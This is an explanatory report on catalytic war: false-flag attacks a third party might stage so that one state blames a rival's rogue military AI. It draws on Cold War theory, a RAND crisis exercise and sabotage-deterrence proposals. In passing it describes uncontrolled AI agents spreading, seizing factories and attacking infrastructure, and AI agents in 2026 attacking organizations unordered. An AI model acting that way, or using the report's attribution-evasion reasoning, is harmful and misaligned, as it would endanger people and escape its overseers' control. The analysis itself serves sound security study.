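# False-Flag and Catalytic Attacks Made to Look Like a Rival's Rogue AI

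## What catalytic war means and where the idea came from

A catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party deliberately sets off for its own ends. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst brings about a reaction between other substances without being changed itself. The third party likewise hopes to start the war and come out unharmed. The idea dates from the Cold War. *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (James Johnson, 2021) describes the fear in the late 1950s and early 1960s that a small or new nuclear power would start an all-out exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union and stay out of it. No such war occurred, and many analysts thought the scheme could never work.

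Military artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the idea. A state whose weapons, sensors or networks run partly on AI might lose control of one of those systems, and its rivals know this. A third party could therefore stage an attack and make it look like such a failure. Nobody has publicly documented an attack of this kind, so any judgment about whether one could succeed has to rest on Cold War theory, deceptions that investigators have exposed, recent incidents with AI systems, and models and crisis exercises.

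In this report, the third party may be a state, an armed group or an AI system acting on its own. The attacked state must decide whom to blame, and the accused state is the one that appears to have attacked it. A false flag is an act meant to get someone else blamed. Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an attack and how confident anyone can be in that judgement.

If the evidence points to the accused state's military AI, its leaders may have commanded the strike, which would make it an ordered attack. The system may instead be a rogue AI, one that takes hostile action its own state or developer did not order and does not control. Or the strike may be a false flag, in which case the accused state was not involved.

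### Other roads to war

The strategist Herman Kahn gave an early and clear account of catalytic war in an essay on the hazards of the arms race, published in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He listed five ways a nuclear war could start, in what he judged to be their rough order of probability: accident; games of "chicken", in which each side commits itself so firmly that neither can back down; deliberate calculation; the gradual escalation of a smaller conflict; and catalytic war. Kahn admitted that the categories overlapped and that a war might well begin in some way nobody had thought of.

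Kahn's category of accidental war covers false alarms, broken switches, human error and officers who act without authority. In a deliberate surprise attack, by contrast, one side chooses war after calculating its chances. Kahn imagined a Soviet Union that had secretly acquired about 300 missiles and could aim six at each of the fifty or so home bases of the American bomber force. If each missile had an even chance of working, each base would have one chance in sixty-four of surviving. A cautious planner might find those odds good enough to attack.

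Inadvertent war, in which leaders who do not want a war lose control of events and get one anyway, lies between the two. Three Harvard scholars, Graham Allison, Albert Carnesale and Joseph Nye, considered it the greatest danger in *Of Hawks, Doves*, published in The New York Times in July 1985. They cited the American reconnaissance plane that strayed over Soviet territory at the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Kahn had already described how events could spiral in this way. One side sees an ambiguous warning and takes a precaution. The other side reads the precaution as preparation for an attack and takes its own, which seems to confirm what the first side feared.

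Catalytic war differs from all of these because it is intended by a third party, not by either of the states that end up fighting. An essay in War on the Rocks groups catalytic escalation with the accidental and inadvertent kinds under the heading "unintentional", which describes the two belligerents but not the third party. The third party succeeds by misleading the attacked state, which believes its rival struck deliberately and responds deliberately. Its leaders may follow every procedure correctly and still be wrong about who attacked them. This fits Johnson's treatment of catalytic war as a form of accidental nuclear war, which he defines as a nuclear confrontation without a deliberate and "properly informed" decision by the states concerned.

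The attacked state cannot tell from the explosion alone whether a rival's leaders ordered it, a fault in the rival's machinery caused it, or a third party arranged it.

### Kahn's ambitious and desperate nations

Kahn introduced the concept with the phrase "as it is usually discussed", so others were already discussing it by the autumn of 1960.

In the usual version of catalytic war, an ambitious nation ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world arranges for the top two to destroy each other, and so moves up two places. Kahn noted that this was one of the main reasons people feared the spread of nuclear weapons. He found it implausible, partly because the risk to the triggering power was so great that he could hardly believe a government would decide to do it and follow through. More importantly, he thought the United States and the Soviet Union would probably adopt slow-reacting systems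 with many stopping points before any decision for all-out war. He did not call it impossible, because a third party that tried hard enough and had a large enough capability might still manage it.

Kahn took the desperate nation more seriously, meaning a country whose leaders believe that only a wider war can solve their problem. In his first example, India was losing a war against China. If the Indians could get the United States to strike China and Russia, their problem would be over, and any way of doing so might seem as good as any other. In his other example, the Chinese felt hard pressed, perhaps over Formosa (Taiwan). They told the Russians that they would strike the United States the next day, and that the Russians might as well join in because American retaliation would hit them regardless. Kahn conceded that both stories sounded somewhat implausible as he told them, but he thought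 one could devise better ones.

The Formosa story involves no deception. China tells Moscow exactly what it is going to do and relies on Moscow's expectation of how Washington will respond. The Indian story does not specify the method. A catalytic war therefore requires only that a third party wants the war and finds some way to make two others fight it, with or without a false flag. Someone may also stage a false flag merely to discredit a rival, without aiming at war. The danger that matters here is a false flag used to start a catalytic war.

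Kahn also tried out a wider definition, which counts as catalytic any use of military or diplomatic power to embroil larger nations or widen a conflict. World War I would then qualify, with Serbia and Austria as the catalysts. But this definition is so broad that it would also cover an ally that openly asks for help and gets it. The narrower sense, which requires a deliberate instigator who wants the two powers to fight, is worth keeping because it is the only one in which the attacked state has to ask whether its apparent enemy is its real one.

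He ranked catalytic war last in likelihood on his list and gave no number for it. Even for accidental war, which he ranked first, he said that it would be hard to convince him the risk was above one in ten a year, and that nobody could estimate the figure realistically. His ranking is therefore an informed judgement from 1960 rather than a measurement.

Another passage in the same essay better shows why a catalytic attack might work. Kahn imagined an American submarine that accidentally fired missiles at the United States. Its commander might warn Washington before they landed, but the Soviets might see the explosions, not know whose missiles they were and decide that waiting was too dangerous. Washington could not be sure that Moscow had noticed nothing, and might think it safer to strike first than to spend minutes persuading the Soviets that it knew they were innocent. Kahn used the case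 to illustrate pre-emption, meaning a strike made in the belief that the other side is about to attack. If a saboteur caused the launch instead of an accident, the result would be a catalytic war. It could start without either government believing a complete false story, as long as each feared what the other might be about to believe.

### Kobe's chain reaction

Two years later, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published an eighteen-page paper on the subject, *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962). According to Johnson's summary, the paper defined catalytic war as the possibility that a third party's actions induce a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed opponents. The attacked state attributes the third party's attack to its rival, and a chain reaction of retaliation and counter-retaliation follows.

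A catalytic attack works only if the attacked state blames the wrong culprit and retaliates. If it identifies the real culprit, the third party has only made an enemy of a great power. Johnson points out that the third party can reasonably count on retaliation, because a nuclear power must have some policy of striking back, whether massive, proportional or otherwise limited, to deter anyone. A threat to retaliate that is firm enough to deter a real aggressor may also be one an impostor can trigger. Johnson adds that the danger grows when one or both states are vulnerable to a first strike, because fear of losing the ability to retaliate pushes them to act early, and that misperception or an irrational act would raise it further.

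### Why many analysts thought it unworkable

The sceptics had good arguments, and it helps to see what each of them rests on.

Very few countries could have tried to start a catalytic war. As late as 1985, Allison, Carnesale and Nye counted only five countries with nuclear arsenals. Excluding the two intended victims left three candidates, and two of those, Britain and France, were American allies. Having so few candidates also made it harder for an attacker to stay hidden. If a nuclear weapon went off and neither superpower admitted to it, investigators would have had only a few other owners to consider.

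Johnson reports that sceptics argued that even if a minor power managed to hide its part in starting a global war, the prospect of exposure would all but guarantee its destruction, and no gain could outweigh that. This is a stronger form of Kahn's first doubt. It is more persuasive about the ambitious nation, which has a comfortable position to lose, than about the desperate nation, which already expects to lose everything and so has less to fear from being caught.

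Kahn's slow systems with many stops would also give both governments time to ask questions before they did anything irrevocable. Johnson likewise credits better early-warning systems, better communication between Washington and Moscow and some tacit cooperation with reducing an already remote possibility. The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling was working on the same problem. In December 1960, *Air Force Magazine* introduced his *Meteors, Mischief, and War* with a call for forces that could survive an attack and so did not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed. It listed "mischief-inspired" attack among the dangers that such forces would guard against, along with accident, pre-emption and false alarm.

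The argument from time is the strongest of these because it applies to every kind of third party, including one that doesn't fear death. But it holds only if people have time. Allison, Carnesale and Nye observed that people can correct for a faulty chip or sensor when they have time, but may have none at the height of a crisis, which is when a third party able to choose its timing would act.

The remaining arguments rest on two assumptions that hardly needed stating in 1960: that the culprit is a state, with territory to strike back at, and that it must use a nuclear weapon of its own.

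### Johnson's revival

Johnson rejects both parts of that premise. His culprits include terrorists, criminals and groups acting on behalf of a state. The threat of annihilation may mean little to some of them, and they don't need a bomb. He widens the definition of catalytic nuclear war to include simulated attacks, such as false alerts, that make one or both rivals think the other is about to strike and that striking first is the best or only option. The third party can do this by interfering with warning systems or with the data that officers and leaders use to assess a situation, or by manipulating what the public believes. He cites a warning in a 2009 study for the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament that terrorists might find it easier to break into a nuclear command system than to build or buy a weapon.

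Johnson (2023) restated the argument at book length in *AI and the Bomb* and asked in a chapter title whether catalytic war is the new "Nth country problem", a Cold War term for the danger posed by each additional country that acquires nuclear weapons. The new version would also count actors that have no nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review in Arms Control Today, says that states and other actors could use AI to exploit the arsenals that nuclear-armed states maintain for deterrence. This is the mechanism Kobe described, but AI makes it easier to trigger.

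This means the list of suspects is no longer short, and some culprits no longer have to fear ruin. Johnson thinks modern conditions have also weakened the argument from time. By his account, operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for missiles aimed at the United States and Canada, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. The time pressure is worse for neighbours such as India and Pakistan, and for any state that would launch on warning, meaning it would fire its own missiles before the incoming ones land.

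But the easier trigger has a drawback for the third party that Johnson's wider definition tends to obscure. A government can expose a false alert by waiting until the missiles' predicted flight time has passed and nothing has landed, whereas a real explosion would still need explaining. Once exposed, the deception may also be traceable. An attack that consists only of false information therefore depends on haste even more than Kahn's version did, and a state able to wait can respond better to it than to a real bomb of unknown origin.

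In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Johnson recounts, in a shorter version of his article for the Modern War Institute, that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. It is alarming that a senior minister of a nuclear-armed state issued a veiled threat because of a hoax. But a tweet is far from a launch order, and Israel's defence ministry corrected the report in one public statement.

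### The double-sided attack

In Kobe's account, a third party strikes one of two rival states and lets it blame the other. Johnson describes a variant, which he calls a double-sided catalytic attack, in which the third party strikes both rivals at once and leads each to blame the other. He thinks this is plausible in cyberspace, where it is hard to tell who carried out an attack.

After a one-sided attack, the accused state knows it is innocent and has no injury of its own to cloud its judgement. It can deny responsibility, open its records and offer to help find the culprit. A double-sided attack removes this weakness by making both governments victims and leaving both accused, so each takes the other's denial for an aggressor's lie. But the third party must keep up two deceptions, and if the governments compare notes, each has evidence the other lacks. They might also grow suspicious because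 they were attacked at about the same time.

The first of three fictional scenarios in Johnson's Modern War Institute article is a double-sided attack, in which a non-state group runs a deceptive cyber operation against two nuclear-armed rivals. To each rival, the operation seems to come from the other. One becomes convinced that it is about to be attacked and strikes first. The other sees the strike as unprovoked aggression, and war begins.

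In the next scenario, two states are already at odds. A third party floods social media and crowdsourcing platforms with false satellite images, 3D models and location data that show one state's mobile nuclear launchers moving suspiciously. The other state cannot tell whether the material is genuine. Its generals press for a response, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike. Johnson acknowledges that the strike might be averted if detection software exposed the forgeries in time, or if the accused state reassured its rival through private or formal diplomatic channels.

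In the last scenario, the instigator is a state. It hires hackers to release a deepfake, a fabricated video made with AI, that shows a second state's senior commanders plotting a first strike on a third state. The hackers make sure the video reaches the third state's AI-assisted intelligence systems. The third state then strikes the second, which escalates because it fears losing its leadership and any advantage in moving first.

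These scenarios illustrate how a catalytic war might begin, but they are not evidence that one would. In each, Johnson assumes the step that Cold War sceptics doubted, that a government would launch on material it had not verified. He also concedes that less sophisticated groups probably could not attack early-warning systems today, though he expects AI to make such attacks easier. The scenarios do establish that the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon to carry out its part of the scheme. Whether the attacked state would respond as the third party intended is as uncertain as it was in 1960.

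In all three stories, the victim is deceived into believing that its rival's leaders or commanders have ordered an attack or are preparing one. Nobody tries to persuade it that the rival has lost control of a machine.

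## Why disguise an attack as a malfunction of a rival's AI

A third party that wants to start a war by faking an AI malfunction needs all of the following to happen in order. It has to carry out the attack without revealing itself. The attacked state has to notice the attack, attribute it to the accused state's AI, and decide whether that AI was following orders or had gone rogue. Finally, the attacked state has to respond with force, and the accused state has to fight back.

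### From the staged act to war

Staying hidden is difficult partly because skill can help identify the attacker. Libicki (2012), in *The Specter of Non-Obvious Warfare*, studied attacks in which the victim cannot be sure who struck, or whether anyone did. He pointed out that few countries can run a special operation without getting caught, so a flawless one shortens the list of suspects. Each new attack also brings another chance of exposure, so a third party probably cannot keep trying until one attempt works.

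For the attack to start a war, the attacked state also has to see the damage, realize that someone or something has attacked it, and look for a culprit. By Libicki's account, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, forced Iran to retire about a tenth of its enrichment capacity early, while the Iranians wondered why their equipment was wearing out so fast. That confusion suits a saboteur, but Stuxnet would have been no use for starting a war while it remained secret.

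A victim that already suspects a rival may need little evidence to blame it for an attack. Libicki suggests that a victim will generally consider who had the means, the motive and the opportunity. He imagines a nuclear bomb in a suitcase exploding in the United States in about 1962. The blast would have destroyed most of the forensic evidence, but Washington would still have blamed Moscow, because only three other states had nuclear weapons and only the Soviet Union had a reason to use one. Suspicion can also make an accident look like an attack. When the American battleship *Maine* exploded in 1898, many Americans blamed Spain, which was then fighting a rebellion in Cuba. But a staged AI attack must direct suspicion at a particular AI system. The accused state must have a system that could plausibly have done the damage, and must be unable to show quickly that the system was somewhere else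 or switched off.

The attacked state has to decide what kind of attack this was and how to respond. Schelling insisted in 1960 that "accidents do not cause war" and that decisions do. He could hardly see how a false alarm or mischief would lead to all-out war unless both sides saw a great advantage in striking first. A third party might therefore deceive the attacked state completely about who struck it and still fail to start a war, because a victim that sees no great advantage in striking first can wait for better evidence.

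The scheme works only if all five steps succeed. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had worked, the whole scheme would succeed about one time in three. At 50 per cent each, it would succeed about one time in thirty-two. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones, but a scheme can look plausible at every step and still be unlikely to work.

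A third party would choose to act during a crisis, because a crisis would make several steps of its plan more likely to succeed. Libicki thinks a state in a crisis is more inclined to treat anything harmful and unusual as an attack. Johnson, in his article for the Modern War Institute, adds that leaders who already assume the worst about each other are less likely to investigate carefully before they settle on a culprit.

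### The missing mobilization

A government that orders a major attack usually prepares for retaliation. It moves forces, raises alert levels and sends orders through channels that a rival may be monitoring. It also has a motive. A third party that fakes the attack cannot easily fake all of this as well. If the attacked state looks for preparations and a motive and finds neither, it has good reason to doubt that its rival's leaders ordered the attack.

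Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, reasoned in a similar way on 26 September 1983, when his computers reported five incoming American missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later said he doubted the warning mainly because he expected the United States to open a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites that had raised the alarm, and the more reliable ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. The alarm was a fault, not a forgery, but the same reasoning could expose an impostor who faked an American attack without the other signs expected of a real one.

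A lack of mobilization, orders or motive can expose a faked deliberate attack, but not a staged malfunction, because a real malfunction would lack them too. Even a pointless attack is plausible as a malfunction. Firing five missiles makes no sense as the start of a planned war, but a malfunctioning machine might do it. The main advantage of the rogue AI disguise is that a third party has to fake only the attack and its connection to the accused state's AI, not a government's decision to go to war.

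In one small example, a forger chose to fake an accident rather than an act of aggression. Johnson mentions a fabricated video that circulated on Russian social media in 2017, which claimed that an American B-52 bomber had accidentally dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. The video was propaganda, and no physical attack accompanied it, but calling the bombing an accident made the forger's job easier. Lithuania is an American ally, so the forger would otherwise have had to explain why Washington would bomb it deliberately.

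Cold War strategists tended to consider two explanations for an attack, that it was an accident or that it was deliberate. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, Bernard Brodie called it "entirely reasonable" to assume that one could usually tell an accidental outbreak from a deliberate attack. He may have been right, but that would not help identify an attack that someone else had staged to look like an accident. Analysts could look for signs that the accused state had attacked deliberately, correctly find none, and wrongly conclude that it had suffered an accident. A lack of mobilization by that state is evidence that it did not order an attack, but it does not distinguish a real malfunction from a staged one.

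The disguise also makes it harder for an innocent government to deny responsibility. Leaders generally know whether they ordered an attack, but until engineers have checked, they may not know whether one of their AI systems carried one out. An honest answer in the first hours might be "we don't think so, but we are looking into it", which is also what a government with a real malfunction would say. By the time the innocent government can issue a firm denial, the attacked state may have already decided whom to blame.

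A third party gains less from this disguise when it imitates a small covert operation. Governments order such operations without visible mobilization, as whoever built Stuxnet presumably did, so the absence of troop movements would not prove that one was fake. Pretending that a machine failed helps most when the attack is so large that any government ordering it would have had to prepare for retaliation.

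A real malfunction should also leave signs. Technicians may have tried to shut the system down before anyone abroad complained, and other copies may have misbehaved in similar ways. Panic among the accused state's engineers would be much better evidence if it began before the accusation, because an accusation would alarm them even if their system had done nothing. An attacked state that is good at spying on its rival could look for this early panic, although finding none might only mean that its spies had missed it.

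### When the attacked state believes the story

A convincing malfunction may spoil the third party's plan. If the attacked state believes its rival has lost control of a weapon, it has less reason to fight the rival and may want its help. Schelling thought that after an accident, or mischief by a third party, the United States and the Soviet Union might be unable to establish quickly what had happened, but each could still assure the other that it was not treating the event as more than an accident.

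The closest thing to a test of this is a crisis exercise run by RAND, an American policy research organization. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The reported player counts add up to 50, with 17 current or former government officials, some of them very senior, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players acted as the president's main national security advisers.

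The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports described similar attacks around the world. The organizers did not at first tell the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

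During the first turn, the players disagreed about how to respond largely because they did not know who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The players saw that they could not do all of this at once. The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation against a rogue AI.

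Once participants learned that the agents were uncontrolled, those in all four runs called international cooperation vital, including with China, and said that a back channel set up in advance would help. The same 26 deaths could therefore lead to a confrontation with China or an emergency partnership with it, depending on how the Americans explained them. A third party that wanted the two countries to fight would have least wanted the Americans to accept the rogue explanation.

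But in the exercise, the rogue agents were attacking everyone, which gave Washington and Beijing an obvious common enemy. In a catalytic attack, the evidence would point to one country's military AI, and perhaps only one country would have suffered. The organizers also presented it as confirmed that the agents had gone rogue, when a real government would probably still be arguing about it. They did not ask what the players would do if the agents had escaped from a Chinese weapons programme, or if someone had only made it look that way. The players asked for ways to find out who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident, so they thought such details would matter.

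The evidence is also thin. Fifty people took part, and the findings come from notes on what they said they would recommend. The organizers adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and Smith and colleagues present the results as an initial view. The exercise gives some reason to think that officials would treat a rogue AI very differently from a Chinese attack, but we can't infer from it how they would treat a rogue Chinese AI, which is the case the third party would be trying to create.

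The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even before they knew who was responsible. A government that leans towards believing it was a malfunction may still not wait to see whether it happens again.

### When the disguise still works

The third party needs the attacked state to blame the wrong country, but it can still get its war if that state doesn't believe the attack was a malfunction. Suppose the accused state says that one of its AI systems may have malfunctioned. The attacked state may take this for a cover story, because a government that had ordered the attack would have reason to say the same thing. It might even explain the accused state's lack of mobilization by supposing that a rival planning to blame a malfunction would avoid visible preparations.

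This reasoning is suspect. If mobilization proves that the rival ordered the attack, and a lack of mobilization proves that the rival is hiding its role, then no observation could count in the rival's favour. The theory is more reasonable if there is separate evidence, such as an intercepted order or a clear benefit to the accused state that only a deliberate attack would explain.

Alternatively, the attacked state may believe that the attack was a malfunction and still blame its rival. Libicki observed that a victim unsure whether another state had sponsored an attack may still hold that state partly responsible if that state could reasonably have detected and stopped the attack but refused to. A government could extend this reasoning to AI and hold any state that deploys an autonomous weapon responsible for what the weapon does. The extension is not automatic, because failing to foresee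 a fault is different from refusing to stop an attack, but the families of the 26 dead and their government may not care much about the difference.

Punishment for negligence would probably be milder than retaliation for an act of war. Libicki notes that a state may require great confidence before it goes to war, but may cancel joint military exercises or research on suspicion alone. That might satisfy a third party that only wants two states to stop cooperating, but one that wants a war would have to hope that a limited punishment escalated.

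The disguise could also lead to war if the attacked state tried to destroy the supposedly uncontrolled system. In the second turn of all four RAND runs, players wanted to counterattack the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In a catalytic attack, the suspected system might be at a military base or data centre inside the accused state. The attacked state might consider a strike there a safety measure, while the accused state saw it as an attack on its territory. War could then begin even though both governments believed the original attack was an accident.

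### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Some strategists already expect states to attack one another's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers what would happen if a state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Rival states would fear that it might succeed and dominate them, or that it might lose control of what it had built, and either fear would lead them to threaten to sabotage the project. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and then to wider hostilities.

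The proposal concerns projects to build very powerful AI, not how a state should respond when a rival's existing military AI appears to have killed people. But loss of control is one of its two grounds for sabotage, and a state that accepted the idea might find it easier to justify destroying a system that already seemed out of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise holds that a rival's misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could be reason enough for sabotage. It adds that such an arrangement would be stable only if each side could see clearly enough what the other was doing.

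Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that states could reliably judge a rival's AI progress. He imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when in fact China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates. Nobody in this example is trying to mislead the United States. The disinformation Arnold discusses comes from a state that understates its own progress to avoid sabotage. A third party trying to start a war would instead want to make someone else's AI look more dangerous than it is. Deliberate deception of this kind should be able to set off sabotage if honest mistakes can.

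*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection. If AI facilities become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the only threat left may be a missile strike. Better security would protect the accused state's systems from a third party, but it would also leave a frightened rival with fewer ways to stop a system without starting a war.

There is some evidence that sabotage need not escalate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, criticizes the proposal mainly because its red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and because sabotage would only delay a determined rival. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also reports that in two series of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides carried on at a slower pace.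 The essay calls this a limited sample, but it is still a reason not to assume that every attack on an AI facility leads to war. An open strike after a deadly incident, however, would be harder to ignore than the covert sabotage in those games.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) later defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that powerful states would probably threaten to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the proposal invents the danger. The argument is less reassuring about forged evidence, because a third party who forged it would be exploiting that same impulse. The original paper also calls for ways to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, but a state would need more than that to establish whether a particular AI had carried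 out an attack.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a later RAND paper, proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient to reduce the urge to strike. It draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable, and its reasoning is close to Schelling's argument for forces that could survive a first strike. The reasoning applies whether the first alarming report is true, mistaken or planted.

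### Gains without a war

The third party may benefit even if the two states cooperate. The attacked state may ask its rival to switch off the suspect AI and every other system of the same type. An innocent accused state might agree, either to calm things down or because it is not yet sure that its systems are safe. If its air defences or drones depend on that AI, it would be weaker for a while, which would give a third party an opportunity to attack it. The RAND players had a similar worry when they asked for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. The trick would achieve little against a state that could put human crews back in charge, or one that refused to disarm while it might be in danger.

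The attacker may also simply want to damage the victim and remain unknown. Libicki thought every attack had some chance of being attributed unless it looked like a complete accident and the victim was completely credulous. A staged malfunction comes close to meeting the first condition, because a victim that accepts it may stop looking for an attacker. But the attacker risks exposure if the victim and the accused state cooperate. The accused state has records of what its AI was doing, and the victim has the wreckage or the affected computers. Comparing the two may show that the malfunction was staged.

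The table sets out what each reading would probably mean for the third party.

| What the attacked state believes | Likely response | What the third party gains |
|---|---|---|
| The accused state's leaders ordered the attack, and any talk of malfunction is a cover story | Retaliation against the accused state | The war it wanted |
| The AI went rogue, but its owner is to blame | Sanctions, broken agreements or a limited reprisal | A damaged relationship, and perhaps escalation |
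| The AI went rogue and may attack again | A strike on the system, possibly inside the accused state | War, if the accused state fights back |
| The AI went rogue and both states are in danger | Cooperation, with pressure to switch off similar systems | Concealment and a weaker accused state, but no war |
| Someone staged the attack | A search for the real author | Nothing, and it may face retaliation itself |

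The third party controls the attack and its timing, but not which explanation the attacked state believes. The rogue-AI disguise would be a large risk for a desperate state of the kind Kahn described, which needs a war to save itself, because the attacked state might believe the disguise and ask the accused state for help. The disguise better suits an attacker that would also be content with a quarrel, a temporary advantage or not getting caught.

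## Who might stage such an attack: states, armed groups and AI systems

Kahn's desperate nation is still the easiest culprit to understand, because its leaders believe they have little left to lose. But in the real cases closest to a catalytic attack, somebody planted a false news story or made a hoax telephone call, and it is often unclear what they wanted to happen next. In 2026, AI agents attacked outside organizations without anyone ordering them to, so AI systems are now possible culprits too.

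### States

A state that depends on a stronger ally has a reason to stage an attack if it fears that the ally will not fight for it. An attack on the protector that appeared to come from their common enemy's military AI would give the protector a grievance of its own. This adds a method to Kahn's Indian story. The weaker state is also unusually well placed to try it, because it may share intelligence and warning data with its protector and so know something about what the protector's analysts look for and which evidence they trust.

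The same closeness makes the scheme dangerous for the ally. The protector's intelligence services probably know the ally's government well, and exposure would lose the ally the commitment it wanted to secure. Even success might be ruinous, since much of the fighting could take place on or near the ally's own territory. So the scheme makes sense only to leaders who expect invasion or collapse anyway and see no safer way to keep their protector committed. Most frightened allies have safer options. They can lobby, offer bases or exaggerate what they know about the enemy, and if caught exaggerating, they can say they made a mistake.

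A rising state can usually gain more by waiting than by acting as Kahn's ambitious nation, which starts a war between two stronger powers in the hope that they will exhaust each other. The war would have to be large enough to exhaust both powers but small enough to spare the instigator's trade, cities and food supply, and the instigator could not control its size once it began. A limited war might leave both powers armed, angry and looking for whoever started it.

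States have better means than any other third party, but even they have found it hard to do great damage through computers alone. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that known cyber operations have almost always had limited, tactical effects. Attackers struggled to predict what an operation would do, had to work within complicated secrecy rules and could not assemble enough experts. He expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts more than the other two problems. That should help a middling state more than a great power, which already has experts. Agents help much less with prediction, and someone who wants to start a war has to predict both the damage and how a frightened government will interpret it.

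The 2017 Persian Gulf crisis is the nearest recent case, although it began with forged quotations rather than a physical attack. On 24 May, the website of the official Qatar News Agency carried a story about a speech in which the emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, seemed to praise Iran and Hamas. SC Media's *Intel officials now believe UAE masterminded hack of Qatari news agency* adds that he also seemed to praise Israel and insult Donald Trump, an odd combination for a Gulf ruler. Qatar said that hackers had broken into the site and invented the quotations, and it sent alerts saying so within 45 minutes, according to The Week's *UAE reportedly arranged hacking of Qatari government sites*. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Egypt soon cut diplomatic ties with Qatar and blockaded it anyway.

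On 16 July *The Washington Post* reported that unnamed American intelligence officials blamed the UAE for the hack. The officials said that senior members of the Emirati government had discussed the plan on 23 May, the day before the story appeared, according to the Daily Mirror (2017). They did not know whether the UAE had carried out the hack itself or paid someone else, according to WGBH (2017). Anwar Gargash, the UAE's minister of state for foreign affairs, called the report completely untrue, and the UAE's embassy in Washington said the country had no role. Qatar welcomed the report as confirmation. The UAE's part in the hack remains an allegation, because it rests on a newspaper's account of what anonymous officials believe.

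Even if the officials were right, the hack would not have been catalytic in the narrow sense, because the UAE was a party to the quarrel, not an outsider to it. Nothing the officials reportedly said suggests that anyone wanted a war, either. The apparent aim was to isolate Qatar, and the Daily Mirror describes the planted story as a pretext for the crisis. A pretext does not have to convince the people who use it, so the four governments may have suspected within the hour that the quotations were false and gone ahead because they already wanted to punish Qatar.

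This suggests that quick exposure may not defeat a false flag. Qatar denied the story in less than an hour, and the public accusation against the UAE came 53 days after the hack, but WGBH reported in July that the feud showed no sign of ending. An audience looking for an excuse to act may be all a third party needs. In 2017, though, that audience was a group of states acting against a single small neighbour, and they risked little if the quotations were false. A government deciding whether to strike a nuclear power would have a selfish reason to check the evidence first.

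The case also resembles a staged AI attack in that the hackers published the false speech through Qatar's own news agency. The Qataris could not simply deny any connection to it, and had to persuade hostile neighbours that someone else had misused a Qatari system. A government whose military AI seemed to have attacked another country would face the same task.

### Armed groups

An armed group may want two states to fight because it is already fighting one and hopes the other will defeat its enemy. It may also hope that a war will weaken a government it wants to overthrow, or draw away the soldiers who are hunting it. In his article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson also worries about apocalyptic groups, which might want destruction for its own sake.

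An armed group has less to fear from retaliation than a state does, but it may still have a lot to lose. Many groups depend on a host government that tolerates them, or on supporters who live where the war would be fought. Most also want credit for what they do, because publicity brings recruits and money. A group that stages a false flag has to give up that credit and trust every member who knows about the plan to keep quiet for years.

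Armed groups' means of staging such an attack are improving. In the opinion essay *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) points out that nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states and sit in known places, while most AI risk isn't confined in this way. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its own models could already find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems, and that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, would soon be able to do the same. If that is right, some armed groups will soon be able to break into systems they can't break into now. They would still need to know enough about the accused state's military AI to imitate it, and they couldn't get secrets from a public model whose developers never had them.

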